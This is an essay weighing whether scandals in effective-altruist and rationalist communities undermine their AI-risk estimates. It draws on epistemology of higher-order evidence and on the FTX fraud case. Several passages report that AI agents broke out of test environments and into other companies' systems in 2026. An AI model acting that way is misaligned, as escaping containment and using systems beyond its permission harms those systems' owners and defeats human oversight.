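# Scandals in effective-altruist and rationalist circles as evidence about the reliability of their AI risk estimates

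## The communities, their claims about AI, and the argument from scandal

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with their time and money, and then act on the answer. The rationalist community is a looser movement that grew up around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong. Its members study probability, psychology and common errors of judgement to form true beliefs and make good decisions. The two overlap heavily, and between them they produced many of the early arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Since 2022, a major fraud, several abuse cases and a series of governance failures have damaged both. Critics now ask whether people who misjudged matters in their own communities should be believed about something as hard to check as the risk of an AI catastrophe.

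### Two movements that overlap

Effective altruism started among philosophers at Oxford. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), by Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, traces it to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, staff there and at the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours coined the name in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply the ideas, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, and they work on malaria, pandemics and factory farming as well as AI. The group is fairly uniform. In a 2024 survey, about 70% leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were men,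 and the average age was 32.

That introduction lists a "scout mindset" among its principles, which means seeking the most accurate picture of the world and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. A movement that presents good reasoning as its chief virtue invites others to judge it by that standard, which is one reason a scandal there looks like evidence about judgement as well as character.

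The rationalist community began separately. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, launched LessWrong in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. The community was concerned with AI from the start. By 2023 or 2024 the institute's staff had concluded that human extinction is the default result of further AI development, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, argued this publicly in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. It shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and employed Ord.

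In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known many rationalists for close to twenty years, groups philanthropy, rationalism, AI safety research and parts of the AI industry together as the "EA formation". He thinks arguments about who is a member lead nowhere, so he looks at whether a shared set of ideas and methods has formed someone. Roughly the same grouping suits the argument from scandal, so "the communities" here means effective-altruist and rationalist circles taken together where they share people, funders and forums. In so wide a group, a fault in one part is weaker evidence about the others. A donor who buys malaria nets and has no opinion about AI lends the AI claims no support, and misconduct by that donor would do little to discredit them.

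### Money, and the turn to AI

A few people fund most of the work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017). The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is about 70% of the total from the funders it lists, though many of the numbers are best guesses and some money may be counted twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million. The FTX Future Fund of the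 cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was another large funder until November 2022.

The interest in AI followed from how the movement chooses causes. Its members look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, and a catastrophe that cut off all future generations would be about as large as a problem can be. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, gave it special weight. Few others were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems further human values even once their abilities match or exceed ours. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wide readership in 2014. People inspired by effective altruism helped to found a research centre at Berkeley and alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Herb Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become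 Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). The communities therefore supplied a good share of the early arguments, money and staff. Someone who worries about AI today may well have picked up the worry from them indirectly, without knowing it.

The communities' claims about AI vary in strength, and the argument from scandal needs claims that people can compare. An AI risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control by a stated date. Loss of control means that AI systems, rather than people, would decide what happens to humanity. The movement's introduction compares our position then to that of chimpanzees now. The date matters because a person can consistently give a low probability for 2030 and a much higher one for 2100, but people often leave it out in conversation.

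### What a witness is worth

Suppose a driver takes her car in for a service and thinks there is a one in five chance that the brake pads need replacing. Her credence, or degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2. The mechanic then tells her that the pads are worn out. His statement is testimony, meaning a person's word taken as evidence for what they say.

Suppose mechanics like him report "worn" nine times in ten when the pads are worn, and three times in ten when they are sound. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.9 divided by 0.3, or 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, multiplies the odds by that ratio. Her odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so her credence should rise to about 0.43.

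Now she learns that the garage has a record of selling unnecessary repairs. If she decides that this mechanic would report "worn" for six sound cars in ten, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and her credence to about 0.27, which is still slightly above the 0.2 she would have held without his report. Her credence would fall below 0.2 only if she thought he was more likely to report "worn" when the pads were good than when they were bad.

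The news would have less effect in two cases. If she had measured the pads herself with a gauge, the garage's record would hardly matter to her. If she had heard only that the mechanic cheats on his taxes, she would have to decide whether a man who does that also misreports brakes.

### The argument in four steps

The argument from scandal puts the communities in the mechanic's place. The scandals are the collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX in November 2022 and his conviction for fraud a year later; accounts of abuse that became public chiefly in 2021 and 2023; and governance failures such as a charity's purchase of an Oxfordshire manor, which most members heard about only in December 2022. From these the argument runs:

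1. The scandals reveal faults in how the communities form beliefs.
2. The same faults shaped their AI risk estimates.
3. Someone's credence in AI catastrophe rests on those estimates.
4. So that credence should fall.

The economist Tyler Cowen published a short version of this argument within days of FTX's collapse, doubting that people who had missed the danger to their own funder could foresee dangers to everyone. People who argue this way don't have to show that AI is safe, only that some of the evidence for danger is weaker than it looked.

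Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. A fraud is evidence of bad reasoning only to the extent that fraud is more common among people who reason badly, and a movement with tens of thousands of members and billions of dollars will probably contain a criminal or two however well its members reason. Even a real fault may not affect the AI work. Trusting a generous donor too much is a misjudgment of a person, and it's not obvious that the same failing would corrupt an argument about how machines acquire goals. The third premise is true of some readers but not others, since someone who worries about AI after studying test results on AI systems has evidence that doesn't depend on trusting these communities.

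The argument from scandal also assumes that the communities' faults made their estimates of AI risk too high. Carelessness can as easily make an estimate too low, so a person should lower their credence only if the faults were the kind that inflate estimates. Even then, their credence should fall no further than what they would believe if the communities had never made their claims.

### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

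The most persistent critic is the philosopher Émile Torres, who published a long essay in December 2025 that called effective altruism a dangerous cult. Torres followed it the next September with *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), as the AI company Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and, Torres expected, to send billions of dollars toward effective altruism. Torres begins with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill met him in 2012 and steered him toward earning a fortune in order to give it away. MacAskill and others later repeated the story that he lived modestly, although he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets. Most of this criticism concerns character, but part of it bears on whether these people's statements can be trusted. People who pass on a flattering falsehood about a donor have either deceived their audience or failed to check,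 and either is a reason to trust their other claims less.

The attack from the US government had a different motive. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others called for slower development. Shares in chip makers fell. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had long complained of a "doomer industrial complex". *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (David Futrelle, 2026) describes Sacks's theory that AI companies talk about safety to saddle their competitors with regulation. Later in September, a Trump political adviser circulated a memo in the White House. Maria Curi and Marc Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new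 front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). In it, the adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also mentioned shrimp welfare, abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, but did not connect Bankman-Fried to any of the rest.

David Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, does connect the scandal to claims about AI risk. He notes that Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022, and that the groups now pressing for AI regulation have worked together for years through effective altruism. He infers that these groups only pretend to be independent. But Strom takes it for granted that AI will change the world without destroying it, and then uses the connections to explain why so many people think otherwise. Because this explanation assumes those people are wrong, it can't also prove that they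 are. At most, the shared history shows that the groups' agreement reflects fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

Critics conflate three complaints: that the communities behave badly, that they have too much influence over policy, and that their claims about AI are false. Only the last is directly about how likely a catastrophe is. The other two are relevant to that question only to the extent that they show how trustworthy the communities' claims are.

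Moral criticism of effective altruism came mostly from the left and centered on Anthropic's flotation. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the Silicon Valley rich embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the day Netflix released a drama about the FTX fraud. Four days later, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis complained that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. Manifund, one of its funding platforms, had just hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted for her part in the fraud. The economist Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, accused people who got rich from AI of using charity to excuse existential risk. Her complaint assumes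 that the risk is real, so a critic can condemn effective altruists and still share their fear of AI.

Justin Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, traces the two nonprofits that supported an open letter back to effective-altruist funders. In the letter, 1,300 employees of the leading AI laboratories asked the government to slow automated AI development. One of the nonprofits' leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. If Wang is right, the letter's organisers should count as a single source. The signatories are harder to treat this way, because they work on the systems in question, and OpenAI and the company Hugging Face had themselves disclosed the break-out that prompted the letter.

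Leaders of the movement have given several answers, not all of which address the argument. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, and that global health has received much more of the money for many years (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He may be right about past years, but the funders in the grant seekers' digest expect their AI safety spending to roughly triple in 2026, and spending on global health has no bearing on whether the AI estimates are sound. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, say that they are not effective altruists, but that doesn't settle much, since people can pick up a community's beliefs without joining it. Nolan and Forlini describe the government's campaign as a way to discredit worry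 about AI before it becomes law, which seems a fair account of the motive. But the other side can be accused of bad motives too, and neither accusation is much evidence about whether the estimates are sound.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism, spends much of *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) on lives saved, which answers the moral complaint. But he also argues that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems would not necessarily do as people wished, and that the hacking incidents of 2026 confirmed the warning. A forecast that came true is evidence about judgement on AI itself, so it should weigh more than a failure to spot a fraudulent exchange. But it supports less than Singer may want, because "AI systems will sometimes disobey" is a far weaker claim than "AI will probably destroy us", and a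 group could be right about the first and badly overconfident about the second.

Rao comes closest to stating the four-step argument in full, and he does so without questioning anyone's honesty; he says his friends in the communities have at least as much integrity as he does. He hypothesizes that the movement's strange and harmful episodes and its strong influence on thinking about AI both came from an abstract, formal style of reasoning that uses little observation, together with a strong urge to act on its conclusions. People trained in this style, he says, readily lower their probability for a claim from 80% to 60% but hardly ever doubt the framework that generates the numbers. A common cause would connect the scandals to the AI estimates, a connection most critics leave out. But the hidden premises Rao lists are mainly about value: which futures matter, which problems come first, and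 who is entitled to decide. A mistake in those premises would distort what the communities choose to work on, but his examples don't show whether it would also distort their estimates of the probability of extinction.

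## Evidence about one's own reliability, and whether it should change a belief

Rao blames one habit of reasoning for both the communities' scandals and their fear of AI. Even if he is right, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe, because how people reached a conclusion doesn't settle whether it is true. The collapse of FTX has no bearing on whether a machine more capable than its makers would pursue the goals they gave it. So the argument from scandal needs the principle, seldom stated by those who use the argument, that learning something bad about how a belief came about is a reason to hold it less firmly. Philosophers have disputed that principle for about twenty years, mostly with examples of people whose judgment may be impaired by thin air or drugs, or who disagree about how to split a restaurant bill. The dispute matters a great deal to some people who worry about AI and hardly at all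 to others.

### The pilot

Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the gauges and correctly calculates that she does. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get the right answer only half the time. Philosophers have written many versions of this case, and this one comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022).

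The gauge readings are first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on how reliably or rationally she formed her belief. Relying on her calculation to fly out over the Pacific looks reckless, so it seems that she should be less confident. But the readings still support her conclusion as well as they did before. In Joshua DiPaolo's version of the case, from *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (2016), a full tank is good for 20,000 miles, the tank is three-quarters full, Hawaii was 16,000 miles from the starting point, and the pilot has flown 5,000. The pilot therefore has fuel for 15,000 miles and 11,000 left to fly, with or without enough oxygen.

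Two more familiar kinds of evidence work differently. A man who has seen only white swans believes that all swans are white, then learns of a black one, which is evidence that his belief is false. A woman believes that a wall is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. She has no evidence that the wall is another colour, but its looking red no longer shows much. Philosophers call this undercutting evidence. Hypoxia is similar in that it gives no reason to think the belief false, but Richard Feldman pointed out a difference in 2005. The woman can look back and see that she responded sensibly to the evidence she had, while Aisha has to doubt whether the readings ever supported her conclusion and whether she weighed them properly.

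DiPaolo adds that the red light matters only to someone who thinks the wall is red, whereas hypoxia would cast just as much doubt on Aisha's conclusion if she had decided that she was short of fuel. He also describes Ron, a Republican, and Don, a Democrat, who each think their own party will probably win the next election. If both learn that they habitually underrate the chances of political outcomes they want, each should become more confident that his own party will win. People who know the direction of their bias know which way to correct, and the correction can be upward. Hypoxia and carelessness have no such direction, so they are equally strong reasons to doubt any conclusion the person reaches.

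### Unreliable without being irrational

Critics of the communities tend to conflate two complaints about how someone formed a belief, that it was unreliable and that it was irrational. Kevin Dorst's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2020) distinguishes them with the example of a student who believes a textbook, unaware that it is full of fabrications. Her beliefs are unreliable, since most of what she takes from the book is false, but they are rational, since people are generally right to trust textbooks. Conversely, someone who believes every word of a crackpot's prophecies is irrational, but reliable if the crackpot really can see the future.

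A close-knit group can go wrong in the same way as the student. Members who believed that Bankman-Fried lived modestly were wrong, but they could have made this mistake without reasoning badly, because the story reached them through a few people they had no particular reason to doubt.

Arguments are filtered too. Dorst observes that people repeat bad arguments because they seem good, so the bad arguments that someone is likely to meet are disproportionately convincing. In his toy model, a listener should end up 80% confident that an argument is good if it is good, and 40% confident that it is good if it is bad. If she starts out undecided, she can expect her confidence after hearing it to average 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. She will therefore tend to be somewhat persuaded, however rational she is. In this model she should still want to hear the argument, because it will improve her decisions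 on average, but she should remember that she was likely to be persuaded anyway.

Dorst is writing about public debate in general. The filter is presumably stronger in circles where people prize ingenious arguments and share them with one another, though that is a guess. In any case, a member can't defend her conclusion just by showing that she reasoned faultlessly from what she had read and heard, because the problem may lie in what reached her.

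### What the pilot should believe

The most natural answer is that Aisha should lower her confidence until it matches how reliable she can expect her reasoning to be, which is called calibration. In *Formulating Independence*, David Christensen describes a logician, Alicia, who deduces from two reliable reports that a certain person wasn't born in May unless another was. She is 0.99 confident. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug under which people who feel sure of such deductions are wrong 30% of the time. She has taken it before and was wrong about that often, even though she felt perfectly lucid. Christensen thinks she should drop to about 0.7, treating herself as a measuring instrument and asking how often readings like this one are right. Adam Elga gave a similar rule for disagreements. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that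 you are right as you would have been if you had known only the circumstances of the disagreement and had not yet thought the question through.

The best argument for Aisha lowering her confidence is that she could otherwise reason that the altitude must not be affecting her, because the readings show that she has enough fuel and that is what she concluded. A pilot who had got the sums wrong could say the same just as sincerely. If this reasoning were acceptable, nobody would ever have to take evidence of their own impairment seriously.

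Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, accept this but find a problem with the simple version. Anton, an anaesthetist, has correctly worked out that dose B is right for his patient. The hospital's cook then confesses to having put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's food. Doctors who have eaten them choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The cook is mistaken about the mushrooms, but Anton has no way of knowing that. Another doctor, Anna, has misread the same medical evidence, settled on dose A and heard the same confession. If expected reliability were all that mattered, Anna would be fully rational to be 0.6 confident in A. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore apply the 0.6 to the dose that the evidence actually favours, so both doctors should be 0.6 confident in B. This preserves the difference between reasoning well and reasoning badly, though Anna can't tell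 that she has reasoned badly.

Some philosophers think Aisha should hold firm. In 2005 Thomas Kelly argued that a well-informed person's disagreement does not, by itself, undermine someone who has "thoroughly scrutinized the available evidence and arguments". On this view, what a body of evidence supports is fixed, like the answer to a sum, and doesn't depend on the state of anyone's brain. Michael Titelbaum argues more formally, from the assumption that nobody can rationally believe something while also believing that it would be irrational to believe it. If the medical evidence makes it rational for Anton to believe that dose B is right, then it can't also be rational for him to believe that this belief is irrational, whatever the cook tells him. Titelbaum concludes that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". The drawback is that Anton may then tell the cook that the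 mushrooms evidently don't work on him, and go ahead with dose B. Daniel Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, doubts that ordinary people always have access to the grounds this view assumes they have, or that those grounds would always outweigh good testimony to the contrary. Kelly himself later moved to a more moderate position, on which evidence about the question and evidence about one's own reliability both count.

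Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has defended a third position, on which Aisha should keep believing that she has enough fuel, based on the gauges, and should also believe, based on the altitude, that she is probably not rational to believe it. Part of the argument is that it is hard to state any rule for lowering one's confidence. Suppose the rule is to believe what your evidence guarantees, except when you have reason to think yourself impaired. You might also have reason to think that you were impaired in applying the exception. A further rule for ranking these rules would be open to the same doubt, and so on, until we reach a rule that applies regardless of self-doubt. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if we allow one such rule, it could not be the rule about the fuel.

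Sliwa and Horowitz reply by extending the example of the drugged doctor over a whole day. Anton works out many doses, gets each one right and is confident of each. He can then infer that he has made no mistakes, although the mushrooms should have made him get four in ten wrong. If his confidence in each dose was rational, he can conclude that the mushrooms never affected him, without checking any dose against anything outside his own reasoning. That can't be a good way to find out whether they did. Whiting describes a detective who, following the same advice, releases a butler he believes to be innocent and asks his colleagues to stop him doing it. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with Aisha but places the fault in her habits. Aisha's belief on this flight follows the evidence, but her willingness to ignore signs of hypoxia will serve her badly on other flights.

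That answer concedes most of what matters to anyone deciding whom to listen to about AI, since people want advisers with good habits. Miriam Schoenfield's comparison explains why both sides seem to have a point. If you must leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to carry out is "leave at 10:30", but the best plan to make is "leave at 10". Similarly, a flawless reasoner would do better, on average, to follow the first-order evidence and ignore the altimeter, but people who sometimes err without noticing do better by planning to lower their confidence. Christensen thinks that Aisha breaks a genuine norm whatever she does, because she ought both to believe what her evidence guarantees and to respect the signs that she is impaired. But he too holds that lowering her confidence is her best option. Nobody who has an AI risk estimate is a flawless reasoner, so lowering confidence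 seems the right policy here too, provided that the sign of impairment is reliable.

### The bracketing rule, and how far it reaches

Anyone who thinks that Aisha should lower her confidence needs a way to block her claim to be immune. They use the bracketing rule, known in the literature as Independence, which says that people may not use the reasoning under challenge to vouch for that same reasoning. The rule is harder to state than it looks. Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. They have equally good records, so neither may dismiss the other just because his own sum came out differently. But if one knows that the other is very bad at arithmetic with sevens, and the bill has three sevens in it, he may take that into account, even though the figures on the bill are the evidence in dispute. So he should set aside the evidence's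 support for his answer, but not the evidence itself. He may still use facts about how he and his friend reasoned, such as whether they felt alert or had sevens to deal with. Christensen's version of the rule therefore has people ask how likely a claim is to be true, given that they reached this conclusion and given what they know about their own reliability, while leaving aside how their evidence bears on the claim.

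The rule risks undermining all our reasoning. As Whiting notes, evidence of bias, wishful thinking and disagreement among able people is common. If each piece of it obliges us to set aside some of our reasoning and find other grounds for trusting ourselves, we will soon have no grounds left. In the extreme case, someone who learns that all her reasoning is suspect has nothing left with which to check it. Churches, universities and governments have scandals too, and nearly everyone's opinions depend on the company they have kept. A defender of the communities could therefore argue that if scandals discredit what the communities believe about AI, similar scandals discredit what their critics believe.

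Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) gives a good account of when evidence about one's own reliability should change a belief. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that people of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both had heard the same arguments. It disturbed him to think that he held his view because of where he had studied. Vavova argues that someone in his position must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason doesn't draw on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects the principle that you must revise a belief unless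 you have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. That principle leads to wholesale scepticism, because nobody can supply such a reason for all their beliefs at once.

She shows the difference with an example. You watch a short video, then read some data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people, and find the data overwhelming. Later you learn that subliminal cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way, and that all the primed participants found the data compelling. You can't reply that the data really were compelling, so you must have been in the other half. The experimenter could reasonably say that the data are compelling and so she wasn't primed, because nothing has happened to make it likely that anyone primed her. She knows only that it's possible, as it's possible that she is a brain in a vat, whereas you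 know there is an even chance that you were primed.

Vavova's principle does not require a person to doubt every belief that has a history. It also does not require her to doubt beliefs so basic that everything else she thinks depends on them, since setting those aside would leave nothing to judge them by. An AI risk estimate is not that basic, because someone who sets aside all her opinions about AI still knows a great deal about fraud, flattery and how often experts' forecasts come true.

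Christensen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He suggests that people are entitled to some trust in their own thinking from the start, and that it takes substantial evidence to overturn that trust. The strength of such evidence varies. If a drug affects 30% of the people who take it, a person who has taken it should worry; if it affects 1%, she should worry a little; if it affects 0.01%, she can ignore the risk. So a defender who points out that other groups have scandals too is wrong to conclude that scandals can never count as evidence. A critic who cites a scandal still has to show that it makes error about AI probable, and how probable.

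### The outsider

Three people might hold the same high AI risk estimate for different reasons. The first is an outsider who has never studied AI. She raised her estimate because people who seemed careful and well informed told her the danger was serious.

She is in the position of the driver with the brake pads, and for her the scandals, like the garage's record, are hardly higher-order evidence at all. They bear on her informants and leave her own powers of reasoning alone. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, remarks that learning that a friend or a thermometer is unreliable raises none of the technical trouble that comes with doubting one's own reasoning. Bayes' rule is enough. Take an instrument that can give two readings, "true" or "false", about some claim, and that is right with probability r whichever is the case. If your credence in the claim is p before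 you look and the instrument reads "true", your new credence should be

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

If an instrument is no better than a coin flip, r is 0.5 and the expression reduces to p, the credence held before consulting it. So an outsider who came to regard the communities as no better than chance would return to her earlier credence. If something else she had read had already put her at 0.8, she would still be worried.

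Even the philosophers most hostile to higher-order evidence should be able to accept this. Kelly's 2005 claim applies to people who have examined the evidence for themselves, and the outsider hasn't. Titelbaum denies that people can be rationally mistaken about what their evidence supports, but the outsider made no such mistake. She was right that a reliable person's word supports a claim, and has since learned that these people may be less reliable than she thought. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, a belief about AI should follow the first-order evidence about AI, and the outsider's first-order evidence is testimony, which has just become weaker. Ronald Dworkin, whose position is perhaps the most extreme, held that people with good reasons for a belief needn't care how they came by it, and can count themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them towards the truth. But the outsider's only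 good reason was that the communities could be trusted, so if she loses that reason, his defence doesn't apply to her.

Many people rely partly on the word of people in these circles, as outsiders do, without noticing. Whiting points out that testimony about evidence is also indirect testimony about the truth. When a detective's assistant says that the clues point to the butler, she gives the detective some reason to think the butler did it, because she would probably not have said so otherwise. Similarly, someone may follow the outline of the argument for AI risk but take a member's word that the usual objections have good answers. To that extent, the scandals bear on her estimate in the same way as on an outsider's.

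### The person who checked

Suppose an engineer with no ties to the communities has read the results of tests on AI systems, looked for the best arguments on each side and reached a high estimate on her own. Christensen has pointed out that Aisha's altitude gives only Aisha a reason for doubt. A colleague on the ground, looking at the same gauge readings and breathing normally, can go on trusting the subtraction. The engineer is in the colleague's position, because any flaw in how people in the communities reason isn't a flaw in her own reasoning. The scandals should barely change her estimate, and the only part they put in doubt is whatever she added because the communities agreed with her.

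This holds only if she is as independent as she thinks. Suppose she read only the essays that members had found most persuasive and never looked for replies. Then Dorst's filter has affected her too. Her reasoning is unimpaired, but someone else chose the evidence she saw. Checking the steps of an argument protects her against other people's bad logic, but much less against their choice of evidence. For that she needs sources the communities didn't select, including some who think the risk is small.

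### The member

The third person learned the arguments inside the communities, perhaps in a student group, from friends whose judgement she admired. When told about the fraud and the other scandals, she says, "I have examined the arguments and they are sound."

If the scandals give good independent reason to think that people like her judge arguments about AI badly, she can't answer that way, because her examination of the arguments is what is in doubt. She is in the position of the person with the puppy. Her reply may well be true, but members who had examined the arguments and got them wrong would make it just as confidently, so an outsider can learn little from it. The rival views help her less than one might expect. If Kelly's early view is right, she may keep her estimate provided that her examination was sound, but she can't establish that from her own perspective, and the members who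 were wrong feel entitled to the same exemption. If Lasonen-Aarnio is right, she may keep her estimate but must add that she is no longer sure it was reasonable to form it, and anyone who asks her advice would want to hear both.

All this depends on whether the scandals are evidence of unreliability. A fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is plainly weaker evidence about how well a member of these circles judges AI arguments than the experimenter's email was about the pet data. It might be closer to the case of the drug that affects one person in a hundred.

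Cohen's case points to another way scandals can matter, even if nobody shows that a fault in judging donors carries over to AI. Vavova thinks Cohen had reason to lower his confidence. Before he considered the distinction, he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. They disagreed, so one had to be wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. With such a reason, he could have kept his view. Vavova's example is the "guru effect", in which students drift into the opinions of a charismatic teacher. If Cohen had known that Harvard's professors were spellbinding and Oxford's were dull, he could reasonably have attributed the disagreement to that.

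A member who knows that able people elsewhere have heard the same arguments and give much lower estimates is in much the same position. Members have had a permitted reason to trust themselves anyway, one that doesn't rest on the AI arguments. Their communities emphasise good reasoning, so they ought to be better than most at judging strange arguments. The scandals weaken this reason, because a community that prided itself on good judgement and then misjudged its most prominent donor has less claim to judge better than everybody else. Without that claim, the member is in Cohen's position, with two groups that seem about equally good and that disagree. She should then move some way towards the others' estimates, but not all the way, because the same reasoning gives them cause to move towards hers.

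She would do better to cite facts about her reasoning that don't presuppose it was good than to say that the arguments are sound. For example, she may have been worried about AI before she met anyone in the communities, or she may have a record of AI forecasts that other people have scored. Singer's point about effective altruists' early warnings is a reply of this sort, since the hacking incidents of 2026 happened independently of anyone's reasoning about them. Anton needed a check of this kind but didn't have one.

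She may also ask what kind of fault the scandals reveal. Christensen describes a doctor, Freny, who uses a patient's blood test to rule out two diseases, one by a simple inference and the other by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes complicated statistical inferences very unreliable but doesn't affect simple ones. She should remain confident that her patient doesn't have the first disease and become less confident about the second. An argument for AI risk also has parts of different kinds. If the communities' fault is trusting impressive people too readily, a member should doubt the parts she accepted on an admired friend's word. If Rao is right that the fault is abstract argument with too little observation, she should doubt the long chain of inferences that ends in extinction but still believe that AI systems broke out of their test environments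 in the summer of 2026.

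## What the fraud, abuse and governance cases show about judgement

What went wrong in the communities determines which parts of the argument for AI risk a member should doubt, but the public record of it is uneven. A jury and an appeals court have settled what Bankman-Fried did, but most of what outsiders know about the warnings about him comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Even a well-documented failure is evidence against the communities' reasoning only if sound reasoners would have been more likely to avoid it.

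### What Bankman-Fried did

FTX was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers deposited money to trade. Bankman-Fried, who also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research, told customers, investors and regulators that the deposits were safe while he spent billions of dollars of them on property, political donations and investments. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) puts the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. The judge said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

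A federal appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026)). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion, which he calls a "crushing fine" (Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). He mainly argues that the trial judge stopped him from showing the jury that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court answered that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, even if he believed he could return it (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026)).

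Bankman-Fried's confidence bears on how he reasoned, though it was no defence in law. Effective altruists often compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and testified for the prosecution, told the jury that he would have flipped a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made the world more than twice as good. She also said he thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit with his utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever does the most good overall.

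If a coin flip has a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, maximising expected value means taking the flip, and then taking it again. After ten flips, the expected value is 1.02 to the power of 10, or about 1.22 times its starting value, but the chance that the world survives is 0.51 to the power of 10, or about one in 840. Anyone who runs an exchange by the same rule will probably lose the customers' money eventually.

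It's harder to say how far this reasoning caused the fraud. Ellison had pleaded guilty and had a reason to please the prosecutors. Traders who have never heard of utilitarianism have also hidden losses and gambled with other people's money to recover them, usually because they feared humiliation. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that the movement had stressed honesty and ordinary moral rules for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he hadn't listened. That reply is fair but incomplete, because a movement that keeps having to warn its members against a conclusion probably has premises that lead there easily. Its advice also made a rich gambler more likely by encouraging able young people to make as much money as they could, since those who end up with billions tend to be the most willing to risk losing everything.

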